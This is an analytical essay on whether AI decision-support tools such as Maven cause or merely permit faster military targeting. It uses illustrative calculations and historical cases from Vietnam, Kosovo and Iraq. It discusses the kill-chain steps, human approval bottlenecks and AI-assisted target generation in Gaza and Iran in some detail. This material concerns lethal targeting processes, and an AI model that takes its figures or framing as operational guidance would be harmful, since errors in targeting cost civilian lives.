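# AI decision support and the speed of military decisions: cause, effect and evidence

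## Decision cycles, tempo and four accounts of what AI does to them

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and offer assessments or options to a person, who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, find possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, and rank the aircraft or guns that could strike them. The best known is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, which the software company Palantir largely built. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

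Officers praise AI decision-support systems mostly for their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds. US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of that year's war against Iran (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Fast operations and AI tools now occur together, but it is much less clear which causes which. The tools may push operations faster, or they may only remove a limit on speed and leave commanders to decide how fast to go. Or governments that already wanted faster operations may have bought the tools for that reason.

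Anyone who wants to change the pace of military decisions needs to know the direction of cause and effect. If the software raises the pace, a defence ministry can change the software, for instance by adding a compulsory second check before approval. If the software only makes a faster pace possible, the ministry would have to change its orders on how many strikes a commander asks for and whose approval each one needs. If the wish for speed came first, withdrawing one product would achieve little, because the buyer would commission another. Reform would have to address the budgets, careers and rivalries that make speed attractive.

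Deliberation is the work of checking evidence, considering alternatives and hearing objections before a decision becomes irreversible. When software saves an hour, staff can use it to deliberate more, for example by checking a target again, or to move on to the next target.

### Boyd's loop and the kill chain

Much military thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. He described combat as a contest between sides that each run through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). As *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) summarises the phases, a force gathers information, analyses it, selects a course of action, then carries it out or reassesses it. Events move on and the loop starts again. A repeating sequence of this kind is called a decision cycle.

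Boyd put the weight on orientation, whereas in the popular version of his idea the side that completes the loop faster wins. Orientation is the commander's picture of the situation, shaped by experience, training and culture as well as new information. It governs what the commander notices, which options come to mind and how the force acts. In a 1987 briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. Speed helped because it could leave the opponent acting on an outdated picture. On this reasoning, a staff gains very little from cycling quickly if its own picture is outdated.

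AI tools affect how decision-makers understand a situation as well as how fast they act. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place decision support in the first three phases of the loop. The software parses raw intelligence, assembles it into a coherent view, then generates and ranks courses of action. Whether that improves orientation depends on the data and the setting. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. It adds that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do next.

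The kill chain is narrower than Boyd's loop. It covers the steps from finding one target to striking it and assessing the result. Sandboxx News's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists the six steps in US doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it if it moves. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon and obtain approval. Engaging means striking the target, and assessing means checking the damage to see whether another strike is needed.

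Militaries run this chain in two ways. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff prepared in advance, and dynamic targeting covers those that appear or move during the operation. In US air operations, the deliberate process follows a 72-hour planning cycle. Planners must match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, an escort and a refuelling tanker. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike, even when everything works. Dynamic targeting is quicker but can handle only a few targets, because commanders hold back only a small number of aircraft for it. If a tool spots a mobile missile launcher an hour sooner, that hour could therefore determine whether a dynamic strike happens at all, while an hour saved on a fixed bunker may not make the strike happen any sooner, because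 it still has to go through the three-day planning cycle.

### Latency, throughput and tempo

"Faster" can mean at least three things, including lower latency and higher throughput. Latency is the time one case takes from first detection to action. Throughput is the number of cases a staff completes in a given period. If ten analysts each spend two hours on a separate target, latency is two hours and throughput is five targets an hour. With twenty analysts, throughput doubles to ten an hour, but each target still takes two hours.

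Operational tempo is the rate of military action over time relative to the opponent. It can stay flat while the other two improve if aircraft or ammunition run short, orders do not call for more strikes, or the opponent speeds up too.

Claims about AI often switch between these measures. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Palantir sells the system he was describing. His figures imply an 84-fold reduction in calendar time and, at 80 working hours per person, a thousandfold reduction in labour, from 4,000 hours to four. Neither ratio measures tempo, because striking 1,000 targets in a day still depends on bombs, aircraft and an order to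 do it.

### One target in the Maven Smart System

Wood and colleagues date decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees; current ones learn patterns from data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision support system as one that takes in data of many kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, shares a common body of information, and connects directly to existing military systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues instead sort the systems by output, into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe a course of action. They add that the word "support" can mislead, since some uses appear to diminish the human role.

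Following one target through Maven, such as a missile launcher parked in a field, shows where people and software are each involved. Maven first combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are from memory rather than measurement, but they suggest that the delay came early in the kill chain.

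Next, a computer-vision model trained to recognise classes of object scans a new satellite picture and puts a box around the launcher. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, described what follows in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (2023). The detection appears at once on the screens of both the imagery analysts and the artillery intelligence officer. The analysts accept or reject each detection, and their verdicts help developers improve the model. The staff then vet the launcher against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards for selecting targets, and a matrix of guidance on attacking them.

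Defense One (2026) notes that US policy requires humans to select all targets. But people make part of that judgment in advance, in documents written before the launcher came into view. A commander who loosens the criteria in those documents increases the number of valid targets without anyone changing the software.

A launcher that passes is added to Target Workbench, a part of Maven that lists targets in order of priority. An algorithm recommends and ranks weapons, and the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). After approval, the software sends the target data to the firing unit's own system, so soldiers don't have to retype coordinates. In a January 2023 exercise, Chabrier-Montijo's cell sent targets this way to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired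 live rounds, and through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. After a strike, new imagery comes into Maven and analysts assess the damage.

Computer vision handles detection in this sequence, and workflow software handles much of the rest, such as routing requests and filling in messages. Large language models, which process and produce text, arrived later. CSIS describes them answering analysts' questions in plain language, working through documents, and looking for patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* (2026), relaying BBC reporting, adds that language models including Anthropic's Claude helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The two kinds of model also fail differently. A vision model may mistake a lorry for a launcher, while CSET warns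 that a language model may confidently present false information or invent a justification for it.

### Four accounts

On the driver account, AI tools themselves raise tempo, so operations would be slower without them, other things equal. Detections could keep arriving and the queue of vetted targets could grow, while staff with less data to collect turn to the next case. CSIS comes close to this view when it credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. It also relays an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and language models add a further fivefold gain. The phrase "what was possible" weakens the claim somewhat because it describes capacity, which a force can leave unused.

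In the enabler account, AI makes a higher tempo possible, but whether anyone uses it depends on orders, rules and resources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, citing press reports, call Maven a "key enabler" of high-tempo targeting in the Iran war. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that commanders now see images with detections in minutes, where they once waited hours. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), he has also said that the most successful organisations changed how they operate rather than only automating existing steps. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former naval intelligence officer, argues more broadly, according to a Georgia Tech summary, that success in war usually depends on the people who use the machines.

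The demand account holds that a prior wish for speed explains why the tools exist and why militaries bought them. Probasco reports that General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones. Army leaders also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Probasco presents this goal as a new vision that followed Maven's early successes, so although it expresses a demand for speed, the tool had already changed what leaders thought worth asking for.

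That sequence fits the feedback account, in which tools and the demand for speed increase each other over time. Use in war seems to have had a similar effect. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a senior Pentagon official who said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the Iran war had begun. Speed at one step can also create a demand for speed at the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition sooner, and propose AI tools for planning resupply.

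### A counterfactual test

These accounts are hard to tell apart while "cause" stays vague. A counterfactual test makes the word more precise by asking what would happen if one thing changed and the rest did not. A tool causes higher tempo if removing it, with orders and resources fixed, would lower tempo. It is an enabling condition if higher tempo needs it but adding it alone changes nothing. For example, a second runway lets an airport handle more landings, but the number does not rise until airlines schedule more flights.

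The second half of the test keeps the tool fixed and changes the orders. To see why both halves are necessary, suppose a staff can manage at most 100 strikes a day by hand and 1,000 with the tool.

| Strikes per day | Unhurried orders | Urgent orders |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 100 |
| Tool, if it only enables | 60 | 1,000 |
| Tool, if it also drives | 300 | 1,000 |

The last two rows are identical under urgent orders. On either account, removing the tool would cut strikes from 1,000 to 100, so a fast campaign with AI cannot by itself show which account is right. The accounts differ under unhurried orders, where an enabling tool leaves the rate at 60 and a driving tool raises it to 300.

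Whether a tool can raise the strike rate when nobody has asked for more depends largely on the form of the order. An order to strike 60 targets fixes the number, so the software cannot raise it. But if the order is to strike every launcher that meets the standard, each extra detection becomes an extra strike, even though the order has not changed. The driver account is therefore most plausible where orders are open-ended and weapons are plentiful.

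The demand account explains why the tool was bought, so testing it requires a different counterfactual: whether the tool would exist without the earlier wish for speed. This account can be true together with either the driver or the enabler account. Testing the feedback account requires a record over time, because it claims that orders change once the tool arrives.

| Account | Remove the tool, keep the orders | Keep the tool, order a slower pace | Evidence against it |
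|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Tempo falls, even under unhurried orders | Tempo falls, but stays above what the same orders would produce without the tool | Units with the tool and unhurried orders act no faster than before |
| Enabler | Tempo falls only if orders exceed what staff can do by hand | Tempo falls with the orders | Tempo rises after the tool arrives, with orders, rules and resources unchanged |
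| Demand | Buyers look for a substitute | Interest in buying such tools fades if the wish for speed has gone too | The tool came first, and nobody had sought speed by other means |
| Feedback | Tempo falls, and later requests for speed ease | Tempo falls, and later investment slows | Requests for speed stay level after the tool arrives |

Militaries rarely remove AI decision support once they use it, and the removals seldom allow a clean comparison. The Pentagon came close in 2026, when it dropped Claude from Maven after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The removal ran past its end-of-August deadline, and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that it showed how hard such systems are to take out once a military has integrated them. Sankar said the change had not hampered operations. But models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had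 replaced Claude, so the episode allows a comparison only between suppliers, and does not show what tempo would have been with no language model at all. The demand account would predict this quick substitution, but a military that merely found the tool useful would probably have done the same.

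## How automating one step changes the whole cycle: a worked calculation

Militaries seldom remove these tools once they have them, so a calculation on paper is a useful way to examine how a tool changes a decision cycle. Two calculations, one for latency and one for throughput, show how much the phrase "AI makes decisions faster" leaves unspecified. All their figures are illustrative except the 3 percent of working time that Drew Cukor recalled staff spending on analysis before Maven.

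### Latency: one target, from detection to strike

Suppose a staff needs four hours to strike a target, and an AI tool then speeds up the first two steps.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | 120 | 2 |
| Choose a weapon | 30 | 1 |
| Obtain approval | 30 | 30 |
| Deliver the weapon | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 93 |

Automation cuts the automated part from 150 minutes to 3, making it 50 times as fast. The whole sequence is only 2.6 times as fast, because approval and delivery still take 90 minutes. Even if the software took no time, the sequence would be at most 2.7 times as fast.

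A cut of this size in one step is plausible. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2003 study in which software cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Here *f* is 150/240, or 0.625, and *s* is 50, which gives 2.58. However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1 / (1 − *f*), or 2.67. The ceiling is lower when the automated step takes a smaller share of the original time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to chip design, gives the example of a step that takes a fifth of the total. Making that step 20 times as fast makes the whole only 1.235 times as fast.

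Delivery and approval now account for almost all of the total time. The tool didn't change the approval step, but approval's share of the total has risen from an eighth to about a third. Halving the approval time would have saved 6 percent of the total before, and would save 16 percent now. Software can't do much about how fast an aircraft flies, so a staff that wants to go faster still will be more tempted to shorten approval, the step where someone is supposed to ask whether the strike should happen.

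### Throughput: a shift's worth of targets

Now suppose a staff of 20 people each work 12 hours, for a total of 14,400 minutes. Each target takes 600 minutes of staff time, so they can handle 24 targets. If Cukor's 3 percent applies to each target, they spend 18 minutes per target weighing the evidence and 582 assembling it. Then suppose an AI tool cuts assembly to 12 minutes per target.

| | Targets per shift | Minutes assembling data, per target | Minutes weighing evidence, per target | Share of staff time spent weighing |
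|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 | 582 | 18 | 3% |
| With AI, same number of targets | 24 | 12 | 588 | 98% |
| With AI, 20 times as many | 480 | 12 | 18 | 60% |
| With AI, about 40 times as many | 1,000 | 12 | 2.4 | 17% |

In the last three rows, the same people use the same software. The tool sets the range of options, from 24 targets with almost ten hours of thought each to 1,200 targets with none, but someone still has to choose the number of targets.

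The last column shows that at 1,000 targets, analysts would spend more than five times as much of their day on analysis as before, but each target would get less than a seventh of the attention it used to. A commander who reported only the increase in analysis time would be accurate but could mislead people about how carefully each target was examined.

If one officer takes 30 minutes to approve a target, that officer can approve 24 in a 12-hour shift, which matches the old staff's output. At 480 targets per shift, approvals would back up unless the force had 20 such officers or the one officer spent only 90 seconds on each target.

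In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College expect human approval to become the bottleneck in this way. They predict that overloaded officers will improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission. They conclude that keeping a human at each decision will not work in high-intensity war. That conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because a commander could instead add approving officers or accept fewer targets.

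### Why the number may rise without an order

The number of targets can go up even if nobody orders a faster pace. With weighing held at 18 minutes, a target that used to take ten hours of staff time now takes 30 minutes. A minor target that was not worth ten hours may well be worth 30 minutes, so a commander who applies the same standard as before will ask for more minor targets.

Gustafson's law describes the same effect when people use extra computing power to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which people can use to do more routine work in the same time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance reviews, similarly notes that an organisation can save hours on each review and then take on more projects or move the freed staff elsewhere.

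A military can use all the time the tool saves to move staff elsewhere. In the example, one person with the tool could prepare the old 24 targets in a shift and still spend 18 minutes weighing the evidence for each. (According to an assessment of US Army exercises quoted by CSIS, Maven reduced staffing needs even more.) At first, no target gets less thought, but there is no spare time to absorb a longer list. If the list later doubles to 48, that person has 15 minutes per target, with 12 needed for assembly and three left for weighing the evidence.

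Rewards can push in the same direction, because a superior can count approved targets much more easily than doubts that someone took the time to resolve. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, relay an anonymous Israeli source's complaint that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they generated. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues more broadly in *The Triage Trap* that speed easily beats judgment when every measure of performance rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation.

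In this way, an enabler can act as a driver, raising the strike rate while the commander's orders stay the same. But the effect depends on the effort needed to produce a target, the number of staff and how superiors judge them, and a defence ministry controls much of that. A limit on targets per analyst, or a minimum time for assessing each one, could prevent the increase without any change to the software.

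### Inherent and induced time pressure

Whether a staff can refuse to go faster depends on where the time pressure comes from. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time pressure, which comes from the situation, from induced time pressure, which comes from a force's own orders or procedures. In nuclear warning, for example, the pressure is inherent because a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch.

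Their example of induced pressure is Israel's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the software generated potential targets faster than people could review them, and that reviewers felt pressure from above to keep up. One source compared the work to a factory. On this account, reviewers were short of time because of what their superiors expected.

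The fall from 18 minutes to 2.4 in the throughput example is also induced. The time is short because somebody wants 1,000 targets by the end of the shift, not because any single target requires a decision that quickly.

Real cases often mix the two. Talbert describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a building. The fuel is a physical limit, but someone chose when to launch the aircraft, and someone can decide to let the target go and look for it again tomorrow. It would be harder to postpone a decision about an incoming missile. Talbert would therefore relax some safeguards in missile defence, where seconds determine survival, and keep the process slow for deliberate strikes, where legality and escalation matter more than delay.

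### When AI buys time for thought

Many supporters of decision support expect it to relieve time pressure. Talbert wants machines to compress complexity so that people can think. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, suggests that software could take over repetitive, data-heavy work and free people for new roles, such as checking that the data and the AI's recommendations are reliable. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar shift towards strategic choices, including compliance with the laws of war, but adds the qualifier "in a perfect world".

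In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Gans and Goldfarb give a general version of the argument. They model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, so one weak task lowers the whole result. Suppose data assembly scores 0.9 and judgment 0.5, for a combined score of 0.45. If a machine takes over assembly at the same quality and the worker uses the freed time to raise judgment to 0.8, the combined score rises to 0.72. They call this the focus mechanism.

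It depends on the worker keeping the freed time. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that firms may instead need fewer workers, or that lower costs may bring in more demand. For a targeting staff, the number of targets per person must grow by less than the factor by which the tool cuts the time per target. In the example, with weighing held at 18 minutes, the tool cuts that time from 600 minutes to 30, a factor of 20. Each target therefore gets more thought than before if there are fewer than 480, and less if there are more.

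Checking the tool's output also reduces the time saved. If staff need another 30 minutes per target to verify what the software has assembled, the break-even point drops from 480 targets to 240. Amoroso and colleagues similarly argue that, in nuclear warning, verifying an AI system's alert could use up all the time it saved. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a similar condition for any overloaded office: AI relieves the overload only if reviewing its output and repairing its mistakes takes less human time than doing the work by hand, and enough of the work goes through the AI.

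For a single target, how a commander can use the time AI saves depends on whether the strike can wait. If the target is a bunker that will still be there in four hours, the commander can use all 147 minutes saved in the latency example to deliberate. If it is a launcher that will drive off after two hours, the old process would have missed it, but the new one takes 93 minutes and leaves 27 to spare. In this case AI gives the commander time to deliberate before an inherent deadline, though the commander could also use those 27 minutes to strike sooner.

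The ICRC wants militaries to design and use these systems in ways that protect time for deliberation. It warns that a faster tempo can put civilians at risk if it prevents thorough analysis, and notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Having more time doesn't guarantee that people will use it to check the systems' output, but experiments can test whether they do.

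### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both calculations use averages, so they don't show the delays that queues cause. Bartolucci and Vivo model cases that arrive at random and wait for human attention. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the staff's capacity already in use. At 80 percent of capacity this factor is 4, and at 95 percent it is 19. When a staff is close to its limit, delays can therefore be long even if each case takes no longer to handle than before.

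The wait also grows when some cases take much longer than others. AI can lower the average time per case and still lengthen the queue if a few of its errors go unnoticed and need long repairs later. In the model, it is rational for reviewers to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unchecked as they get busier. Bartolucci and Vivo treat an unnoticed error as extra work, which fits faulty computer code better than a strike on the wrong building, because later work can't reverse the strike.

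The calculation in the throughput table counts a minute of weighing as equally useful early in the shift and after hundreds of decisions. Hill and Gerras expect overload and fatigue to impair judgment. If they are right, 18 minutes per target would be less useful with 480 targets than with 24.

Some work, such as a commander's judgment, can't be divided among more people the way a list of targets can. Liang cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project increases the time they spend coordinating. Other work can overlap, although the latency example runs every step in sequence, and Madison and colleagues describe current command processes as slow and linear. If a lawyer can review a target while someone else chooses the weapon, the total time depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, as *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, and speeding up a step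 outside that chain doesn't shorten the total.

The model's most doubtful assumption may be that assembling evidence is separate from weighing it. While spending hours pulling records from separate systems, an analyst may notice that two records disagree. The ICRC warns that one system can merge several steps that each used to involve a person, leaving the last person only to approve or reject the result. Talbert adds that a commander can't weigh alternatives that the software filtered out earlier. Even a commander with the full 588 minutes would then spend them checking the one target the software displayed.

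## Faster targeting before AI, from Vietnam to Iraq

Earlier wars offer a rough comparison for AI tools, because the US military spent decades shortening its kill chain with sensors, ordinary computers and reorganised staffs. In the Second World War, turning aerial photographs into a finished target package could take weeks or months, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a 2026 commentary by the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella.

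### Igloo White

In the late 1960s the United States wanted to stop supplies moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, through jungle its forces could not see into. Operation Igloo White scattered 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the route. Aircraft relayed the signals to IBM computers at a base in Thailand. The computers predicted where a convoy would be, and strike aircraft flew to those coordinates. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, Kevin T. Baker's 2026 essay on American targeting from Vietnam to Iran, puts the operation's cost at a billion dollars a year.

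The system automated the search for targets but was bad at identifying what it had found. A sensor could pick up a vibration without distinguishing a truck from an ox cart. North Vietnamese troops exploited this by playing recordings of engines, herding animals past the sensors and hanging buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights failed to find the wreckage, airmen invented a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" to explain its absence. Baker argues that the system's own output was the only measure of its performance, and that nobody outside had the standing to challenge it. But the CIA evidently did check the claims, so the problem may have been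 more that the Air Force was free to ignore outside evidence than that it lacked any.

Haste doesn't explain these errors. With the same sensors and twice as long to think, the staff would still have struggled to tell a truck from a recording of one. In Boyd's terms, this was a failure of orientation. The computers let the Air Force act quickly on a false picture, and the damage reports then reinforced it.

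### Scuds and the ten-minute goal

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers that drove away after each shot. By the time American radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away. The usual planning cycle of up to 72 hours was far too slow for such targets. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, reported that a strike on a new target could take a day or several days to arrange, unless one of the few bombers free to roam an area spotted it.

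Here the time pressure was inherent, because the launcher's crew decided when to leave. The US military came to call such cases time-sensitive targets, and its definition went well beyond missile launchers. The official wording, quoted in U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting*, covers targets that endanger friendly forces and also "highly lucrative, fleeting targets of opportunity". Commanders decide what counts as lucrative, so they can make targets urgent that were not urgent the day before by adding a category of person or vehicle to the list.

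Around 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, challenged the service to hit emerging targets in "single-digit minutes". He later made this one of his top priorities as chief of staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), the goal contributed to the decision to arm Predator surveillance drones with Hellfire missiles. This is strong evidence for the demand account, at least for drones, because the wish for speed helped to produce the weapon.

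### Kosovo: 2,000 targets and one embassy

During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, demanded 2,000 targets. Jon Lindsay served in that war and wrote about it in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). As Artificial Bureaucracy relays his account, the demand made it easy to justify almost any target's connection to the government of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

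The CIA proposed only one target during the war, a Yugoslav government procurement directorate in Belgrade. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists.

The State Department knew that the embassy had recently moved there, but the military's database of facilities still listed the old location. The target had passed several reviews, and Lindsay attributes their failure to what he calls circular reporting. Each review relied on the one before it, so the growing stack of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while repeating a single mistake. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts. When someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, he could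 not put a concern into words, and the strike went ahead.

An invented example shows the effect of circular reporting. Suppose three reviewers each miss a wrong location one time in five. If each checks it against separate evidence, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the second and third only confirm that the first has signed, all three still miss it one time in five. Cutting those two reviews would save time without reducing accuracy, and giving the two reviewers another week would not improve it. In Belgrade, the outcome depended on whether anyone consulted a source with information about the move.

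The building also could not move, so any time pressure in this case was induced. Clark's demand is the obvious possible cause, although the evidence for that link is circumstantial. The same process produced hundreds of targets that NATO struck without incident. Some journalists also doubt that the strike was a mistake, and if it was deliberate, faulty reviews would explain very little. Columbia Journalism Review recounts a report in *The Observer* that Western officials had discovered the embassy was transmitting messages for Milošević's army. The US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called that story "balderdash".

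Lindsay later found a related problem in special operations targeting in Iraq. Once a suspect had a PowerPoint slide, staff found it harder to question the assumptions behind it as the hunt gained momentum and the file grew. They had more ways to build a case against a target than to check it, and they grew reluctant to ask whether the man was a potential ally or had done anything wrong. Spending more time on a case made doubts harder to raise, so a slower process was not necessarily a more careful one.

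### Armed drones and the rules for using them

In November 2002 the CIA used an armed Predator drone to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. Until then, a surveillance drone that found a moving target usually had to follow it until another aircraft arrived with a weapon. The armed Predator carried its own missiles and sent video to its operators by satellite within seconds. Arming the drone required no AI, and it could remove most of the hour that delivery took in the earlier latency example.

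Approval rules could still slow decisions. Lieutenant General David Deptula directed the US air operations centre early in the Afghan war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he recalls that policy, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, delayed decisions. At first, the general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb dropped in Afghanistan.

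Deptula says these restrictions led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, and Deptula is recalling rules that constrained his own work. But his question is a fair challenge to any argument for slower approval, because the harm from passing up a target is hard to see, whereas investigators can visit a building bombed by mistake. His account also fits the enabler view closely.

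### Iraq in 2003: from days to about an hour

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, striking a newly found target usually took about an hour and sometimes only 20 minutes, according to StrategyPage. In 1991 it had taken a day or more, at least 24 times as long. These figures come from an unsigned article rather than a timed record, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but other accounts describe the same change in how air forces worked. Finn reports in *Air Aspects of Operation Iraqi Freedom* that on 24 March 2003 only about 200 of more than 800 attack sorties went against targets planned in advance. By 2006, according to *The Tech That Took Out Zarqawi* (2006), jet crews over Iraq typically took off with only the vaguest idea of what they would find.

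StrategyPage attributes much of the gain to better communications, more people on the ground and a dedicated team in the air headquarters. New sensors, weapons and training also helped. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), a doctoral thesis by a US Air Force officer on air operations from 1991 to 2003, adds that commanders learned to delegate decisions to speed them up.

Kometer also identifies a risk in the new arrangement. Aircrews had once carried out the whole kill chain, but now they often performed only the last steps, after people elsewhere had found and approved the target. Kometer argues that people drift away from the written procedures in quiet periods. When the pace rises and the groups depend on each other at short notice, their habits are no longer compatible, and accidents become more likely.

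Assessing the results, the last step of the kill chain, also fell behind. It had been the weak step in Igloo White thirty years earlier too. A senior officer in the operations centre said afterwards that the force could strike large numbers of targets faster than it could track its own progress. Staff began to infer hits from mission reports and the type of weapon used, and aircraft sometimes attacked the same target again unnecessarily.

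### Garlasco's fifty strikes

Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the invasion, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were accurate, but none of the fifty killed its intended target.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for fifty failures in a row. If each strike had even a 6 percent chance of success, independent of the others, all fifty would fail less than one time in twenty. The strikes may well have shared sources or methods, in which case a single flaw in the intelligence could have caused many of them to fail.

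*Artificial Bureaucracy* describes this as the fastest US targeting cycle up to then, and Baker concludes that it was too fast for the staff to discover that they were hitting the wrong buildings. The record of failures doesn't establish that. If a leader had already left a house, another day of checking would have made the information a day older. More checking could have led someone to cancel the strike, which would have spared the people in the house but not killed the leader. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, Heinloo blames civilian deaths in the leadership strikes on both haste and overconfidence in the intelligence, which seems closer to the evidence.

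The time-sensitive targeting team still estimated the likely harm to civilians before each strike and chose weapons to reduce it, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), a military public affairs article. Even a careful estimate of this kind can take for granted that the leader is inside the building. How success was measured also mattered. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* presents a B-1 bomber's diversion to a leadership target as a demonstration of how well the method worked. By that standard, destroying the building counts as a success regardless of who was inside.

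### Fyfe's comparison of British-led and American-led shifts

*The Evolution of Time Sensitive Targeting* (2003), by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, covers the period from the Scud hunt to the invasion of Iraq. It comes close to a comparison that historical cases rarely allow, in which the technology stays constant and the people in charge change. According to Barnes & Noble's description of the book, Fyfe had been a senior offensive duty officer in the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. He drew on draft lessons reports, oral histories, interviews, briefings and his own experience. He wanted to improve the rapid targeting process further, so he had no obvious motive to praise delay.

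Royal Air Force officers held senior positions in that centre. Ritchie, in *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation Telic*, counts 55 RAF personnel embedded there, and Kometer lists an RAF wing commander as assistant chief of the cell that handled time-critical targets. Some shifts therefore had a British officer in charge and others an American.

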